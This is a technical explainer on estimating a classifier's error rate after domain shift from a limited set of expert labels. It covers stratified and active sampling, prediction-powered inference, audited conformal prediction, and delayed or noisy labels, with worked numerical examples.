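A haematologist who labelled a random sample of the new cells could discover that the classifier was swapping lymphocytes and monocytes. The sample must include confident predictions, though, and an operator's existing labels often leave these out. For example, under selective prediction, experts label only the high-entropy inputs.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 target inputs, 7,500 with low entropy and 2,500 with high entropy, and experts find that 45% of the high-entropy predictions are wrong. The overall error is 11% if all the low-entropy predictions are right, but 34% if 30% of them are wrong. The operator could not distinguish these cases by labelling only high-entropy inputs, even all 2,500, because the cases differ only in the low-entropy predictions.

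### Sampling every entropy level

The remedy is stratified sampling, which draws labels at random from every entropy level:

1. Fix the model and its temperature, and compute the entropy of every target input.
2. Divide the inputs into groups by entropy, for example at the referral threshold.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Have experts label the samples without seeing the classifier's predictions.
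5. Compute the error rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of all inputs.

The operator in the example labels 100 inputs from each group and finds 8 errors in the low-entropy sample and 45 in the high-entropy one. The estimated error is

0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 45% = 17.3%

Each low-entropy label represents 75 inputs and each high-entropy label represents 25. Without the weights, the estimate would be 53/200 = 26.5%, which is too high because half of the labels came from the harder quarter of the inputs.

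For groups with shares W, error rates e and n labels each, the standard error is

√(Σ W² e(1 − e)/n) = √(0.75² × 0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.25² × 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 2.4 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.7 points. With 200 labels drawn at random from all 10,000 inputs, the interval would be about plus or minus 5.2 points.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For a given total, the interval is narrowest when each group's number of labels is proportional to W√(e(1 − e)), a rule called Neyman allocation. Here the rule assigns 62% of the labels to the low-entropy group, because that group is three times as large as the high-entropy group.

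| Interval | Random labels | Equal split | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 220 | 175 | 166 |
| ±3 points | 610 | 486 | 459 |
| ±2 points | 1,371 | 1,093 | 1,033 |

The operator doesn't know the error rates in advance, but can use the first 200 labels to plan the rest.

The standard error formula fails when a sample contains no errors. With 0 errors in 100 low-entropy labels, it would give that group an uncertainty of zero. It is better to find the error rate p at which a sample of 100 would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3%, so the group could still contain about 220 confident errors. To lower this upper limit to 1%, the operator would need 299 labels without an error.

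Stratifying by a classifier's output is an old idea. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) formed its groups from these outputs alone. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by predicted model performance and reported efficiency gains of up to tenfold over random sampling. The example's gain is much smaller because both of its groups still contain right and wrong predictions.

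### Active testing

Active testing gives each input its own chance of selection instead of using a few groups. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, chose inputs one at a time, favouring those on which they expected the model to do badly, and corrected for this with weights. If q is the probability of selecting an input as the m-th of M labels from a pool of N, its weight is

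v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. An input with a smaller chance of selection gets a larger weight.

Entropy can be a poor choice for setting these probabilities. Suppose the 10,000 inputs have a mean entropy of 0.2 nats, and the operator selects 200 in proportion to entropy. An input with an entropy of 0.01 nats has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being selected first, and a weight of about 20. If its prediction is wrong, that label adds 10 percentage points to the estimated error instead of the usual half a point. Most samples would contain no such input and give an estimate that is too low, even though the estimates are correct on average over many samples.

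Setting a minimum selection probability limits this problem. If the operator averages each selection probability with the uniform probability, the same label adds only about one point.

Kossen and colleagues found that sampling by entropy beat random sampling for one network on handwritten digits but did worse for a ResNet on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-100, entropy underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. Using an ensemble to choose the inputs caught most of these mistakes and roughly halved the number of labels needed. All these tests used images from the source domain, where an ensemble's members are less likely to share errors than after a shift.

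Later results were mixed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) obtained accurate estimates while reducing the computation needed to choose which examples to label. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that individual weights did no better than random sampling when models wrote free-text answers. They instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by the entropy of its answers. This required an average of 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling, close to the quarter saved by Neyman allocation in the example.

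When allocating the sample, they added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 0.5, so no group was sampled at more than 1.7 times the rate of another. This protects against cases where the smaller model is confident about questions the larger one gets wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a label-free estimate with a correction from labels. For a classifier's error rate, the procedure is:

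1. Predict the chance of an error for every target input, for example as one minus confidence, and average these predictions.
2. Label a random sample of the target inputs.
3. On that sample, subtract the average predicted error from the actual error rate.
4. Add the difference to the average from step 1.

Suppose the average predicted error is 10% over all 10,000 inputs and 9% over the 200 labelled ones, but the model actually misclassifies 16% of those 200. The predictions are 7 points too low on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate for all the inputs is 17%. This is one point higher than the labels alone suggest because the sample contained slightly easier inputs than the pool.

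The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual errors. With a large pool and the best scaling of the predictions, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with labels alone. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the labels, but a correlation of 0.2 saves only 4%. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that when the operator also has to estimate the scaling from the labels, the method can do worse than the labels alone, and helps only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels.

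A domain shift that makes the classifier confidently wrong lowers this correlation and so widens the interval, but the correction still removes the bias. This works only if the labels come from the target. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) states this requirement, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers the case where the labelled inputs differ from the rest. In its example, a social media company labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. The company must then correct for the difference and decide whether it wants the error rate for all comments or only for the unlabelled ones.

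*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with active testing. The experiments evaluated simple classifiers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using up to 500 labels and another model's predictions for the correction. The combination usually beat random sampling, while the original active testing method did worse than random sampling on both datasets.

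Domain shift can also worsen the choice of which inputs to label. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) name shift as one cause of unreliable uncertainty scores. In a survey experiment with a poorly trained model, labelling the most uncertain cases gave less precise results than random sampling. To address this, they mix the two sampling rules, choosing the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, this gives results at least as precise as random sampling.

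An operator can also use these methods to monitor a classifier continuously. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) simulates drift by gradually corrupting the labels. Combining predictions with a few labels detected the drift much sooner than using the labels alone. Treating predictions as labels raised an alarm even sooner, but it was a false alarm because performance had not yet crossed the limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* gives a procedure of this kind that guarantees a bound on false alarms without making assumptions about the shift.

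### Changing the system with the labels

The same labels can help the operator choose a new referral threshold. If the system in the first example refers all 2,500 high-entropy inputs, the estimated error among its remaining answers is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the error is below 5%, the operator would have to lower the threshold and find no errors among at least 59 labelled inputs below it. Rabanser and Papernot recommend setting thresholds with such confidence bounds instead of the observed error rate.

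The operator can refit the temperature with the earlier procedure, using target labels instead of source labels. If the operator sampled by entropy, the fit must apply each label's weight, here 75 or 25, to avoid overrepresenting difficult inputs. The earlier classifier's logits always differ by 3, and its target accuracy is 60%. With 200 random labels, its measured accuracy could easily be between 53% and 67%, which corresponds to temperatures from 23 down to 4.3. Although this temperature range is wide, the resulting confidence is within seven points of the true accuracy, whereas with the source temperature it was 20 points too high.

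The operator can decide whether to keep an adapted model by comparing it with the saved original. Their accuracy can differ only on inputs where their predictions disagree, and the operator can find these inputs without labels. Suppose the models disagree on 800 of 10,000 inputs. Experts label 100 of the 800, chosen at random, and find the adapted model right on 65, the original right on 25 and both wrong on 10. Adaptation has then raised accuracy by an estimated 8% × (0.65 − 0.25) = 3.2 percentage points, plus or minus 1.3. The operator cannot estimate either model's overall accuracy from these labels alone.

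Labels used to choose a model overestimate its accuracy. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 84% on 200 labels by luck. Choosing among many thresholds causes the same bias. The operator should therefore divide the labels at random before looking at them, use one part to choose the model or threshold, and keep the other for a single final test.

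### Audited conformal prediction

With a few hundred target labels, an operator can also train a model to recognise where the old classifier still works. Zhou and colleagues call this the audit model. Their method, audited conformal prediction, uses it to build prediction sets, which may contain several classes:

1. Divide the labelled target inputs at random into two parts.
2. On one part, mark each of the old classifier's predictions as right or wrong. Train the audit model to predict these marks from the input, the classifier's entropy and confidence, and similar information.
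3. Use the audit model to revise the class probabilities. With two classes, if the audit model gives a prediction a 70% chance of being right, the predicted class gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.
4. On the other part, set the limit that determines how many classes enter each set, so that the sets contain the correct class for 90% of inputs.

The 90% guarantee holds for any shift and any audit model, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. However, it is an average over all inputs, so it would be satisfied by sets that always contain the correct label for the easy 80% of inputs but contain it only half the time for the difficult 20%.

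A second version therefore sets separate limits for groups defined by the audit model's score. The guaranteed coverage for truly difficult inputs falls if the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group. For example, if 20% of inputs are difficult and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, it falls from 90% to 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.2 = 79%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, using 200 to 5,000 labels, and on images of lymph node tissue and CIFAR-10 photographs, using up to 2,000. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but fell below that on the difficult inputs, even after refitting the temperature on target labels. Retraining the classifier improved coverage on those inputs but made the prediction sets unnecessarily large. The audited versions also improved coverage on those inputs, while keeping the sets small.

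In the main image tests, 90% of the target came from the source domain, so the audit model mostly had to find a small shifted subgroup. A shift that affects every input may leave fewer differences between inputs for the model to detect. The method is also limited because the audit model has few labels to learn from, and some of those must be kept for calibration. In the earlier label-noise example, the audit model could learn how common the errors are but not which predictions are wrong.

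### How many labels each class needs

Average coverage can also hide classes for which the sets nearly always omit the correct answer. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, used clip art to calibrate prediction sets for 65 kinds of object and tested them on photographs. The sets contained the correct class for 98% of all photographs, but for only 19% in the worst class. Using the clip art to set a separate limit for each class raised the worst-class coverage to 86%. In another test, where the shift was between two collections of recorded human actions, worst-class coverage stayed near zero with either approach.

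They prove that, without assumptions about the shift, source labels and unlimited unlabelled target inputs cannot determine the right limit for each class. Including every class in every set guarantees coverage but makes the sets useless. Any label-free rule that guarantees coverage for every class must make its sets larger than necessary for some targets.

With target labels, finding the limits for K classes to within ε takes a total number of labels proportional to

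K × log K / ε²

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. Going from 5 classes to 60 takes about 30 times as many, because there are 12 times as many limits to find and each needs about 2.5 times as many labels. Each limit needs more labels because all the limits have to be right at once, and more classes mean more chances for one to be wrong. Han and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

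The formula leaves out the constant, but their procedure has an exact minimum. To guarantee 90% coverage for all K classes with 95% confidence, each class needs m labels such that

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/(2K)

The minimum number of labels per class comes from the same zero-errors calculation, with a stricter confidence level to allow for the number of classes. It is 51 for five cell types and 74 for 60 classes. If a class has fewer labels, the procedure has to include that class in every set. In a 60-class experiment with 74 labels per class, the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which has no such guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

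Rare classes require even more labelling. If basophils make up 1% of cells, finding 51 of them takes about 5,100 randomly chosen cells. Labelling only the cells that the classifier predicts are basophils would take less work, but would miss the basophils it assigns to other classes.

### Late, costly and doubtful labels

Some labels, such as whether a bank's customer has defaulted, arrive months after the prediction. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the labels received so far is out of date but not biased if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. Otherwise it is biased. For example, a bank has no labels for the loans it refuses, because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid them.

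The delay can also carry information about the label. In an example from *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a website visitor who has not bought anything after a week is less likely ever to do so. Suppose 20% of predictions are wrong, and labels arrive within a week for 90% of the correct predictions but only 30% of the wrong ones. After a week, the operator has labels for 72% + 6% = 78% of the inputs, and the apparent error is 6/78 = 7.7% instead of 20%. Waiting until every label in a random sample has arrived removes this bias, but the estimate then describes an earlier period.

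In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), when labels were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after performance began to fall. When they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off during the simulation. Performance can be estimated from the model's confidence until labels arrive, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates are usually too high when the relation between inputs and labels changes, which is when monitoring matters most.

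When experts must produce the labels, cost is the main constraint. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) studied hospital monitoring, where clinicians review patient charts. For each patient, the method decides which of several predictors to run and whether to pay for a review. At budgets where this choice mattered, the confidence intervals were 10–40% narrower than with a single predictor. Choosing when to request labels can also help. The *WISE-ATTA* adaptation method requests more labels early in a stream of new data, when the model fits the target least well.

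Expert labels can also be wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a model with 94% accuracy against such labels does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of merging several experts' opinions into one label and treating it as certain. An operator can instead keep the individual opinions and report the error rate separately for inputs the experts agree on.

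Label mistakes distort the estimated error rate most in the low-entropy group, because the classifier makes few real errors there. Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong on 5% of these inputs and the experts are independently wrong on 3%. The classifier and the labels then disagree on 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.7% of inputs, so about three of the eight errors in the first example could be the experts' mistakes. More labels of the same quality would not remove this bias.

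A second expert can re-examine the cases where the classifier and the first expert disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) describes heart recordings on which a model's confident "errors" coincided with wrong or ambiguous labels. In one case, the patient had two rhythm disorders but the label named only one. The second expert should also check a random sample of the agreements, without seeing either answer, because the classifier may have learned the first expert's mistakes.
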